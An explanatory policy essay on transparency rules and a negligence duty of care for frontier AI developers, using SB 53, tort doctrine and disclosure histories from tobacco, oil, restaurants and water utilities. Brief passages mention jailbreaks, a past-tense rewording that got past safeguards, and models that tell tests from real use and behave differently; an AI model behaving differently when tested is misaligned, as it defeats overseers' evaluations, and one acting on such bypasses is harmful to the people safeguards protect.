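# Transparency Rules and a Duty of Care for AI Developers

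## What are transparency rules, and what is a duty of care?

Transparency rules and duties of care are two legal tools governments use to try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). A transparency rule is a law that requires a company to disclose specified information to the public, a regulator, an auditor or another party. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Judges developed most duties of care case by case, but legislatures can also create them by statute.

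California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, mentions both transparency and due care. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish information about their safety practices. Lawmakers state in the findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) that they aim to increase transparency, but add that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the risks they can foresee.

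### Frontier models and the companies that build them

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as questions, into outputs, such as answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first run the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it when it makes mistakes. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with narrower data and a scoring process that rewards the outputs they want. Because no one designed the model's individual abilities, developers find out what the finished model can do largely by testing it.

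A model of this kind can write software, draft letters and answer questions about chemistry. Specialists call it a foundation model because many other products are built on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for California's governor, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models of their time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and in SB 53 they based it on computing power. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later rounds of training. Computing power is only a rough measure of capability. Developers can now also improve a model's answers by using more computation while it produces them, and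 a threshold based on training doesn't count that.

A model's developer is the company that trains it, and its deployer is the company that offers it to users or builds it into a product. OpenAI is both. It trained GPT-5, and it runs ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. A shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model is only a deployer. Developers also use models inside their own companies (internal deployment), sometimes before the public has heard of them. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the handful of companies that dominate the field.

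### Why the developer knows more than anyone outside

A developer knows what data went into its model, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders usually know little of this. Bommasani and colleagues write that in 2024 major developers averaged 34% for openness about training data, 31% about measures to reduce risk and 15% about the effects of their models once in use on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard compiled by researchers. Developers have good reasons to withhold some information, because competitors can copy published methods and attackers can exploit weaknesses that are disclosed too early.

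Outsiders who doubt a developer's claims about a model cannot repeat the training run to check them, as they could repeat an experiment in many sciences, because it costs too much. Models used only inside the company are even harder to examine, because outsiders may not know they exist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how a regulator has no power to demand facts such as a system's training compute and uses until it has established that the law covers the system, even though coverage depends on those same facts.

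The companies also have an advantage in expertise. Ramakrishnan observes that many of the independent groups that test models for dangerous abilities were founded and are largely staffed by former employees of the leading companies. Many of these people probably still have a financial stake in their old employers, and the groups depend on the companies' goodwill for access to the models. An injured person looking for an expert witness may find that most of the candidates have some reason to stay on good terms with the defendant.

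### Three choices in a transparency rule

Anyone who drafts a transparency rule has to decide what companies must disclose, to whom, and when.

Transparency rules can cover many subjects. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose more about how they acquire data, manage risk, and protect their models from theft, what they test before release, and where in the economy their models are used. A rule on testing might require a one-line statement that tests took place, or it might require the methods and scores. Outsiders can check much more when they have the scores.

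The same authors lean towards disclosure to the public, since citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. They make exceptions for commercially sensitive material, which can go to a government agency that keeps it secure, and for details of a specific vulnerability, which should go first to the people who can repair it.

The timing of reports matters a great deal, though it gets less attention. A company may have to report before it releases a model, on the day of release, at fixed intervals, or after something has gone wrong. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state quarterly confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Reporting after the event is routine in aviation and vaccine safety, where regulators collect accounts of accidents and side effects and look for patterns.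 The right time depends on the danger, and a report due on release day would come too late if the harm happened during testing. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine researchers who test a model's abilities by prompting it to write a computer worm, which then escapes and spreads to millions of machines.

None of the three choices settles how safe a model has to be. According to a 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 set no particular standards for developers' safety plans and only made developers explain what they do. The bill's drafters regarded this as a light-touch approach and hoped that publicity would make up for the lack of standards. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour transparency, concede that it guarantees neither accountability nor redress for people whom AI has harmed.

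### The duty of care and the four elements of negligence

The duty of care is far older than AI and covers almost everything people do. Under the law of the US states, everyone must take reasonable care to avoid injuring other people or damaging their property. The duty does not depend on a contract. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the AI Liability Directive, a proposal that the EU abandoned in early 2025. The proposal defined a duty of care as a "required standard of conduct" for avoiding damage to legally protected interests, including life, property and fundamental rights.

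Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. It is the most common kind of tort, which is a wrong for which the injured person can sue. The person suing, called the plaintiff, must ordinarily prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) uses the example of a driver who looks at a phone and causes a crash. If the driver hits a pedestrian and breaks the pedestrian's leg, the duty is the reasonable care that motorists owe pedestrians, the breach is looking at the phone, and the broken leg is damage the law recognises. To prove causation, the pedestrian must show that the leg would not have broken if the driver had been paying attention, and that the link between the inattention and the injury was direct enough. The link is usually direct enough if the injury was foreseeable, meaning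 that the driver could reasonably have anticipated an injury of that kind.

If one element is missing, the claim fails. A driver who texts all the way home and hits nobody owes nobody compensation.

A judge or jury decides what counts as reasonable care, and can find that a common industry practice falls short of it. In 1932, a US court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver on board, although going without one was common at the time.

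Negligence law also protects people much less against purely financial loss and emotional distress than against physical injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan describes a careless developer whose model, working as a sales agent, malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Under settled negligence doctrine, the customer has no claim against the developer, because the developer had no duty to guard against such a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cover it.

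Under strict liability, a person who keeps a wild animal or stores explosives in a town must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Many scholars would apply a similar rule to AI, and some courts may decide that AI models are products, whose sellers are subject to partly strict liability. For now, according to Ramakrishnan's reading of US law, ordinary negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers.

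### Rules before harm, liability after it

Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish three ways the law can push a developer towards safety. Regulation can require a precaution in advance. If the developer ignores the requirement, the regulator can fine it, even if no one was harmed. And if harm occurs, a court can make the developer pay the victims.

Transparency rules belong with the orders given in advance. A company that misses a reporting deadline has broken the law on that day, with no victim required. Negligence needs a victim. It still affects what companies do beforehand, since a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, but the effect depends on the firm's guess about future lawsuits. (A legislature can also write a duty of care into a statute and let a regulator enforce it before any injury, which mixes the two approaches.)

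In the 1980s, the legal economist Steven Shavell explained why neither regulation nor liability is enough alone. In the model from *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), regulators set the wrong requirements because they know too little about the risk. Liability falls short because people who cause harm may never be sued, or may be unable to pay for all of it. Using both is generally better. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) added the cost of running each system to the comparison.

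Frontier AI is a hard case on nearly all of these counts. Regulators know far less than developers, which favours liability. But the worst harms could exceed what any company can pay, and some victims may never sue the developer because they don't know AI was involved, as when a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login. Both points favour rules set in advance.

### One test result under both tools

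A hypothetical developer, Alder, is about to release a new model. Its staff ask forty volunteers with no laboratory training to plan the production of a harmless microbe that is about as hard to handle as a dangerous one. Half can use the model and the web, and the rest can use only the web. The volunteers with the model write noticeably better plans. But the trial is small, and a better plan doesn't show that a volunteer could produce the microbe, so the staff cannot tell whether the model would help an attacker. Real companies have faced similar uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

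Suppose a transparency rule requires Alder to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses severe risks and what it does about them, and to issue a transparency report on its tests and safeguards with each new model. Alder complies in full. In a truthful report published on time, it describes the trial, gives the scores, acknowledges the uncertainty, and states that it considers the risk acceptable and has added no special safeguard. If the rule sets no standard of safety, the regulator has no grounds for complaint.

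A duty of care would require Alder to do what a careful developer would have done after seeing that result. Such a developer might have run a larger trial, added a filter to block requests about dangerous microbes, given the model only to vetted customers at first, or held it back. How much of this is reasonable depends on how likely and how large the harm is and on what the precautions cost, and a filter costs far less than an epidemic. If Alder did none of these things, it was probably careless, even though it reported the result candidly.

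A year later, a user with no training makes a pathogen with the model's help. People fall ill, and one of them sues. The damage is plain, and the duty is fairly easy to show, since strangers were foreseeably at risk. To show breach, the plaintiff points to the missing filter. This argument is stronger if Alder's competitors had one, because courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Causation is the hardest element to prove, because the plaintiff must show that the attacker used this model and would have failed without it or with a filter in place. Alder will answer that a stranger committed a deliberate crime, and courts tend to excuse a defendant when such misuse was unforeseeable. But the report that satisfied the transparency rule shows that Alder had foreseen the misuse, so it is now the plaintiff's best evidence.

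Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a closely parallel case in which a company releases a system without proper checks or safeguards and a criminal uses it to build a destructive computer worm. They think the company would plausibly be liable under existing law. They also note that courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability.

A developer can also break a transparency rule while taking good care, as Alder would have done if it had installed the filter but filed its report a month late. Alder was careless not to install the filter, but it would have paid no damages for negligence if there had been no attack, because nobody would have had an injury to sue over.

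### When the developer does not know either

Suppose instead that the two groups of volunteers had scored alike because the testers wrote clumsy prompts. Alder would then truthfully report that it had found no sign of danger. The plaintiff would have to persuade a court that a careful developer would have tested more thoroughly, and Alder would reply that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Developers are often closer to this second version than to the first. According to Bengio and colleagues, test results depend so heavily on the choice of prompts and questions that it is hard to prove a model cannot do something. Researchers have got past safeguards just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. Some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, but nobody can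 yet give comparable assurances for a frontier model.

Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but they don't know everything. A law can force a company to share what it knows, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the value of this is limited by the information the company has. This is partly why they want outside researchers to test models too. Negligence law has the same limit, because it covers only harms a developer could reasonably have foreseen, and it may make the problem worse. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating the dangers of their own models, while society relies on them to discover those dangers. In the lawsuit over the pathogen, Alder might have been better off if it had never run the trial, unless the court held the failure to test against it.

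## How could disclosure prevent harm?

Publishing a safety report makes a model safer only if it leads the developer to change something. This can happen when people outside the company read the report, understand it and respond in a way that gives the developer a reason to change, or when the developer's own staff act because they know outsiders will read it. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call this sequence the "action cycle". When regulators set an ordinary safety standard, they tell a company what to do. Under a transparency rule, the company has to judge from other people's reactions whether and how to change, so the outcome is harder to predict.

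The cycle is very short in Los Angeles County, where restaurants must display an inspector's hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Customers can understand the grade at a glance and eat somewhere else, and the owner notices the lost business. Disclosure is harder to make work for hospitals, and a report on an AI model has more in common with a hospital's report than with a restaurant's grade. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and it urged public reporting of serious errors. Fung and colleagues judged the state reporting systems ineffective. Telling an error from an unlucky outcome often took an expert investigation. Patients still chose hospitals on the advice of doctors and friends, and insurance and distance left many of them little choice. Officials also struggled to enforce accurate reporting because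 few people witness a medical error.

### Developers

The fear of lawsuits gave Alder, the hypothetical developer, a reason not to run its microbe trial. A rule that requires Alder to publish an assessment of biological risk gives it a reason to run the trial. The rule can prevent harm only if it demands a specific assessment and Alder's staff carry it out seriously. The result then has to reach managers who can delay the release and who care enough about how it will look in public to do so.

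This chain can easily break at the first step. If the rule asks only for a description of Alder's approach to risk, Alder can write one without running any new tests. Bommasani and colleagues argue that reporting need not cost much, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. That is a fair answer to complaints about cost, but where companies already have the information, the rule causes no extra testing, and any benefit has to come from more people seeing it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that benefit to come through competition. Once companies publish their safety practices and outsiders verify them, a company that does less than its rivals will stand out, which could lead to a "race to the top". However, a company won't stand out for skipping a test that all its rivals skip too.

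Developers could also learn from one another's failures. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, often works on other companies' models too. If a developer reports one quickly, its rivals can repair their own models before an attacker tries it. This requires the developer to notice the problem and report it, an agency to pick out the report and pass it on, and the rivals to test and fix their models.

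Bommasani and colleagues find weak points at several of these links in other fields. Compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. If the definition of an incident is too broad, serious reports are hard to find among the trivial ones. Reading the reports also costs money. The US cybersecurity agency's programme for mandatory incident reports is expected to cost several billion dollars over ten years, though the benefits probably far exceed that. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a short list of harms and lengthen it as reports come in. They also think reporting works best when companies and regulators both want the problem solved. Alder, for example, would probably be quicker to report an attack by a stranger than a bad decision by its own managers.

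### Researchers

An outside researcher who wants to check Alder's results needs the methods and scores, access to the model, and permission to test it. Companies' terms of service often forbid safety research. If the researcher finds a flaw, someone who can fix it has to hear about it and act.

Even a detailed report can omit a fact that researchers need, such as whether a particular document was in a model's training data. Researchers need to check this because a good test score means little if the model saw the questions during training. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that no law requires developers to tell researchers whether a document was included. California's law on training data, AB 2013, requires only high-level summaries. The paper, several of whose authors also worked on the California report, calls this a "specification gap",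 a mismatch between the purpose of a rule and the information it makes companies disclose. Researchers also cannot easily get the answer from the model itself, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it when asked.

The last link, repair, can fail even when the problem is well known. Computer scientists warned about poor security in the 1970s. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Bommasani and colleagues write that policymakers had responded to individual incidents instead of reforming the structure of the network. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained when the internet became a commercial network. More disclosure would have done little to fix them, since the warnings had already been published.

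### Lawmakers

Lawmakers can use disclosures to find out which precautions are practical and which developers are neglecting them. If most developers report that they screen requests about dangerous microbes and two report that they do not, a legislature has good evidence that screening is feasible and some reason to require it. For this to prevent harm, officials must be able to understand and compare the reports, a majority must then vote for a rule, and an agency must enforce it.

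AB 2013 lets each developer publish its summary in any format. Shen and colleagues point out that California had already tried privacy disclosures without a standard format, and critics called them "functionally useless". Government agencies also have few AI experts to read what companies send.

Some companies may disclose as little as they can. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books might face a much more expensive lawsuit. Shen and colleagues think such a developer could rationally break the disclosure law.

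Companies can also stop a disclosure rule from coming into force. When Massachusetts tried to make cigarette manufacturers disclose their ingredients, Philip Morris opposed the rule through trade associations and other businesses, according to *Hiding in the Shadows* (2015). This made the opposition look local and broad, although Philip Morris had organised it.

### Buyers and insurers

Buyers can put pressure on a developer if they read its report, compare it with others, find a safer model that does the job, and switch. The developer then has to notice the lost sales and realise that safety was the reason.

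Ordinary consumers rarely do more than read a disclosure. Shen and colleagues give the example of US federal home loans, where borrowers receive so many disclosures, on some 50 different forms, that they struggle to understand the risks. Shen and colleagues would rather aim AI disclosures at journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain them to everyone else. But even a well-informed buyer needs another model to choose. Developers train their models on much the same internet text, so it's possible that every model good at writing news has learned from copyrighted articles.

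Companies may also respond to disclosure rules in ways that defeat their purpose. When US food companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because they were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting it than for under-reporting it. People with a sesame allergy presumably had fewer foods to choose from. In Fung and colleagues' terms, the rule had effects but was not effective, because it changed behaviour without advancing the policy's goal. An AI developer could similarly warn of every imaginable risk with every model.

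*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) lists conditions under which information helps bring about change: someone has the formal power to compel the organisation to act, publicity would damage its reputation, or people can switch to another service. A bystander who catches a disease that someone made with Alder's help can't switch, because they were never Alder's customer. Buyers may avoid a model that leaks their data or gives them bad advice, because those failures harm them. They have much less reason to pay more for protection against an epidemic that would mostly harm other people.

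Insurers are in some ways better readers of disclosures, since they employ experts and lose money if they misjudge a risk. An insurer could charge Alder less if it installed a filter, or refuse to cover it without one. Bommasani and colleagues mention insurance only briefly, as a way to make markets give more weight to public safety. For insurance to prevent harm, Alder has to want cover, the insurer has to turn a technical report into a price, and the price has to be high enough to affect a decision about a release. Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and few exist for AI catastrophes. Insurers also have little reason to worry about harms for which no court would hold Alder liable.

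### "Trust but verify"

The California report is the most developed official argument for relying on these chains. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier AI. A draft came out in March 2025 and received more than 60 sets of comments, and the final version followed in June. The report takes no position on any particular bill.

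Bommasani and colleagues start from an "evidence dilemma", a phrase they take from an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. If lawmakers act on weak evidence, they may impose useless rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Bommasani and colleagues propose rules that generate evidence in the meantime. Under their "trust but verify" approach, lawmakers draw on developers' knowledge of their own models but arrange for independent people to check what developers claim. Developers have to disclose their claims first so that outsiders can check them.

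*Transparency Rules and a Duty of Care for AI Developers* makes fairly modest claims for disclosure without checking. It describes transparency as a means to accountability that is "often insufficient", and concedes that the effects of transparency are hard to measure because they are diffuse and indirect. Much of the argument therefore rests on history, particularly that of two industries that knew more than they told the public.

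### What the tobacco companies knew

Researchers outside the tobacco companies also had evidence about smoking and cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024) traces the link between smoking and lung cancer to a 1939 paper by two surgeons, which an article in a leading medical journal confirmed in 1950. The companies' own research also supported the link. In 1954 their chief executives, with the help of John W. Hill, a public relations man, set up a research committee to fund science that would keep the question open. Bommasani and colleagues quote "Doubt is our product" as a tobacco executive's summary of the strategy.

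Tobacco companies were still denying the danger of addiction in the 1980s. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (2018) quotes an internal memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, which called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". A company could hardly argue that addicted smokers had freely chosen to smoke. In 1998, after heavy losses in court, the four largest companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years.

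Bommasani and colleagues believe earlier disclosure would have changed a good deal. The first US cigarette warning label, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied against anything stronger, and they fought a proposal in South Dakota to print a skull and crossbones on the packet. Bommasani and colleagues argue that stronger warnings would have led to larger changes in smoking, though they don't estimate how much larger.

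There is some evidence that smokers would have acted on a warning. The US Surgeon General's report of 1964 linked cigarettes to lung cancer and found a much lower risk for people who smoked only pipes or cigars. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* (2016) reports that public health figures advised smokers who would not quit to switch to pipes or cigars, and that cigar sales boomed.

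The tobacco companies' files would have added little to what doctors already knew about smoking and cancer. They would have been useful for ending a controversy that the companies were paying to prolong, because a company cannot easily dispute its own results. Disclosure would probably have mattered more on addiction, because smokers suing the companies could have used the evidence years earlier.

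### What the oil companies knew

In 1968 researchers commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade body, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. Scientists at Exxon (now ExxonMobil) later forecast the warming. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared 16 temperature projections, found in 12 company documents from 1977 to 2003, with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with what happened, a share that Bommasani and colleagues misreport as the accuracy of the forecasts. On average the company's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but the documents and temperature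 records are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

In public, the oil industry stressed the uncertainty about climate change. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the risks. Six months earlier, John Laurmann, a Stanford engineer, had warned the institute's own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

Bommasani and colleagues' conclusion that independent assessment could have given policymakers the evidence they needed to act seems only partly right. Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers that anyone could read, and Supran and colleagues stress that the company knew as much as academic and government scientists did, which also means that it knew little more. Congress had a serious forecast in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen presented his warming projections, although the Potsdam Institute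 for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) rates them as somewhat less skilful than those ExxonMobil's scientists modelled. Publishing the internal memos would have made the industry's denials much harder to believe, but it would not have given lawmakers a fundamentally different picture of the climate.

### How far the analogy holds

Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies were. For example, they publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. Bommasani and colleagues reply that they do not assume AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies, and that it remains to be seen whether AI companies will keep their public commitments.

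A bigger difficulty is that an AI developer may not know about a danger, whereas the tobacco and oil companies did. If a law had forced a cigarette manufacturer to open its files in 1960, the public would have read about cancer. Under the same law, a developer whose tests had missed a danger would honestly report that its model seems safe. Readers may take that report as an assurance, which could leave them worse off than if they had read nothing.

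In another way, disclosure is needed more for AI than it was in the two cases. Doctors could count lung cancers and climate scientists could measure carbon dioxide without the companies' help, but outsiders have no victims to count before an AI catastrophe happens. If Alder's staff discover something alarming in an internal test, they may be the only people who know about it.

Much of what developers know is inconclusive evidence of danger, like the result of Alder's small trial. The tobacco and oil companies misled the public largely by exaggerating uncertainty. AI developers can point to plenty of real uncertainty, so an outsider who reads only their conclusions can't tell whether they are being candid or evasive. This is a strong reason to require developers to disclose their methods and scores as well.

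### Transparency washing

Some critics think the emphasis on disclosure serves the companies' interests too well. Zalnieriute (2021), in *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age*, examined transparency initiatives at IBM, Google and Facebook and argued that these drew attention to minor points of procedure and away from the companies' power and conduct. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which rates developers' openness, lists transparency washing among its limitations, along with the risk that companies will game the scores.

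According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025), a 1989 planning document shows that tobacco companies knew their voluntary codes on labelling and marketing did not work. They promoted the codes anyway to avoid binding rules and gain credibility with governments. A transparency law is binding, but companies could use it in the same way if legislators treated it as a substitute for safety rules.

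Bommasani and colleagues respond to the objection that transparency may be futile. They argue that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely because governments, journalists, academics and campaigners can all work from the same information. They also call for clear standards and a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that nobody will use the reports, but it is less convincing against Zalnieriute's complaint that transparency can crowd out stronger measures even when people read the reports.

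Writing the plan into law would help with both problems. For example, when a developer reports that it cannot rule out its model helping novices make a biological weapon, the law could require a regulator to review the developer's safeguards within a fixed number of days and let the regulator order better ones.

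## Has mandatory disclosure worked in other fields?

Researchers have measured what happened when governments made restaurants, water utilities, factories and surgeons disclose how well they perform. Two rival views have shaped how people interpret the results. The more hopeful one is the action cycle, which Fung, Graham and Weil describe in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure changes behaviour when it fits into decisions people already make. Customers need the information while they are choosing, in a form they can grasp quickly. The policy also has to last, because companies look for loopholes and old information loses its value.

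In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that disclosure usually fails. They say it works only if lawmakers pick the right information, companies supply it properly, and readers understand it and use it well, and they think it unlikely that all of this will happen. Each new form also competes with every other form for people's attention, so a disclosure that would be useful on its own may go unread.

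For a while, both supporters and critics of mandatory disclosure praised the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that Fung, Graham and Weil made the grades their model of good disclosure. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who called disclosure in general a "spectacular failure", once described the Los Angeles result as an "emblem of simplification".

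### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display their inspection grades, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

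Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), treated this abrupt change as a natural experiment. They used the results of every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 and tax records of sales at 13,544 restaurants. They estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before 1998, a restaurant's sales had not depended on its hygiene score. After the cards went up, a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than one with a B.

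Higher scores might only mean that inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for illnesses that people usually catch from food. They compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California over the same period, using the latter to estimate what would have happened in Los Angeles without the grades. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. They also compared food-related admissions with admissions for digestive disorders unrelated to food. They concluded that the grades had cut food-related admissions by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified, officials or commentators cited the illness finding.

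Ho and colleagues believed the finding too. Then, while planning a randomised trial of grades in the Seattle area, they discovered that hospital admissions fluctuate too much to reveal even a 20% effect reliably. To find out why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles, they gathered hospital records back to 1983 and the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must send to health departments. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California and peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's hospital data begin. The main source was apparently a single large egg ranch. Egg producers then tightened their safety practices, and infections fell across the region. Between 1994 and 1999, salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell from 25.2 to 11.8 in Los Angeles and from 24.8 to 11.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which did not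 grade restaurants. In 1998, the year the grades arrived, cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in Orange County.

Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. It produced an effect just as large, although no county there had changed its policy. They also found that the model wrongly assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Food-related admissions there were falling while the others were rising. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimate went from a 24% fall in illness to a 2% rise.

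Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, maintained that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, replied that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles. The supposed benefit also appears in full across the region in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most of the roughly 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles.

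The salmonella outbreak is the much more likely explanation. The grades could still have improved health, because the corrected estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit of 10%. But there is no longer good evidence that the best-known success of mandatory disclosure prevented any harm.

The evidence that customers care about grades is stronger. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the sales figures, and a later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made the restaurants less likely to earn another warning. The scores themselves are less reliable. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) studied more than 700,000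 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group founded by Fung, Graham and Weil, reports that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

### Drinking water in Massachusetts

Reports on tap water have some of the best evidence in their favour, even though they look unpromising under Fung, Graham and Weil's theory. Few households can choose their water company, and the reports come once a year, when customers have no decision to make.

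A 1996 federal law required water utilities to tell their customers every year which contaminants they had found and which legal limits they had broken. Larger utilities had to mail the report to customers. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the rule led utilities that had to mail the report to cut total violations by 30–44% and the more severe health violations by 40–57%.

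A study of one state gives limited support for a general conclusion, and larger utilities may have improved for other reasons. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) therefore used national data for 1990–2001, matched similar water systems before comparing them, and again found that disclosure reduced health violations. The basic duty to disclose had the most consistent effect, while the evidence that mailing or online posting added anything depended on the statistical model. This supports the broader claim that disclosure helped but weakens the Massachusetts result, which was specifically about mailing.

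Baker and colleagues also checked whether utilities had cut the violations customers would notice while letting others rise, and found no sign of it. Utilities' responses also didn't vary with their customers' demographics or politics. If angry customers had driven the improvement, one might expect a larger effect where people were better placed to complain. Managers may not have wanted to sign a letter admitting that their water had failed to meet legal standards.

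The main remaining doubt is whether the violation data are accurate. The Transparency Policy Project notes that a 2011 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was less optimistic than the Massachusetts study. The auditors found that states had misreported or failed to report about a quarter of the health violations they should have reported to the federal government. If officials became more reluctant to record violations once customers would read about them, part of the recorded improvement was not real.

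### Factories that report their own pollution

This doubt is much more serious for the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which more than 21,000 US industrial plants report the toxic chemicals they release. Congress created it in 1986. Reported releases fell by 42% between 1998 and 2003, according to Trellis' *2003 Toxics Release Inventory Shows Continued Decline in Chemical Releases*. Supporters of disclosure often credit the fear of bad publicity for the decline.

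Most plants estimate their emissions instead of measuring them, often with decades-old formulas for the average emissions of an industrial process. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the plants' reports with readings from government pollution monitors to see whether the air had become cleaner. Companies had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show matching reductions. De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural sets of measurements, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who invent or guess figures tend not to reproduce it. The reports on lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit the pattern, and they concluded that plants were not reporting these chemicals accurately.

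Even if the decline is real, plants might have cut pollution anyway because of other laws, new equipment or lower output. In a 2008 presentation, Bennear used additions to the list of reportable chemicals to separate the effect of publicity from these other causes. If publicity works, a plant should cut a newly listed chemical faster than the chemicals it already had to report. Bennear found only limited evidence of this, usually not statistically significant, with a small improvement in a couple of industries. The reported total can also fall by much more than pollution does. Most plants have to report a chemical only if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or otherwise use more than 10,000, so a plant that falls just below the threshold can stop reporting the pollution it still releases.

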